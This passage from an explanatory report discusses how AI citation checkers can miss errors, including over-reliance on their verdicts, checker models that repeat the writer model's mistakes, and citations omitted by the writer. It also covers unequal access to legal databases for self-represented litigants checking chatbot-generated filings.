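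These examples show how people treat citations, but they don't show how a checker's verdict changes that behaviour. Badalova and Mayr tested the software on its own, as did the Princeton team. To measure over-reliance on a checker, researchers could give two groups the same report with known errors, show only one group the checker's verdicts, and compare how many errors each group finds. They should report results separately for the errors the checker passed, because readers who see a reassuring verdict are likely to miss those.

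A checker can reduce the risk by showing a specific result, such as "Found in CourtListener; later history and content not checked", instead of a green tick, so that readers can see what they still need to check. Badalova and Mayr advise against treating any tool's output as a final decision.

A checker built on a similar model may also repeat the writer's mistakes. Suppose a model misreads 100 sources, and a checker with independent errors would catch 80 of the misreadings. If the checker misreads 50 of the 100 sources in the same way, it can catch only about 40. Using fixed code to look up a volume number or compare a quotation with its source avoids this problem. The problem remains when a model judges whether a source supports a claim, so it is worth using a different model, showing it the source without the writer's summary, and having people read a sample. The human sample is necessary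 because two models from different companies may still share training data and weaknesses.

Even a perfect check of every citation cannot reveal what the writer left out. A memo might cite one small study that found no benefit from a vaccination campaign and omit five larger ones that found a benefit. The citation would pass because the small study exists, has not been retracted and supports the sentence that cites it.

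A separate search can find some of the missing evidence. A citator lists later cases that criticise the ones in a brief, and a second agent can search for studies that contradict a report's main claims. In court, the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for contrary authority. American professional rules also require lawyers to disclose binding authority that directly contradicts their client's position if the other side has not. A research report usually has no opponent, so whoever commissions it would have to assign someone to look for contrary evidence.

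### Unequal access to databases

The people most exposed to false answers from chatbots are often the least able to check them. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. The rules in Florida, Connecticut and the Tenth Circuit also apply to people without lawyers. A large firm can look up a Westlaw number in seconds, but a tenant fighting an eviction may have only free websites, which often lack unpublished decisions and a citator.

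Public libraries fill part of the gap. Divorce.law, a legal information site, notes that Florida's county law libraries offer free access to Westlaw or Lexis and that the state's supreme court publishes its opinions online. A library helps only people who can get there during opening hours and know how to use a citator. Researchers without university subscriptions have a similar problem with paywalled papers.

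Courts could reduce the inequality by running the same existence check on every filing and sending both sides the result before a judge sees it. They could also require lawyers to give an unrepresented opponent copies of any decision that is available only in a paid database. Neither measure would show a litigant whether a case is still good law. Courts would have to pay for public access to a citator to make that possible, or an open citator such as the Free Law Project's would have to become good enough to rely on.
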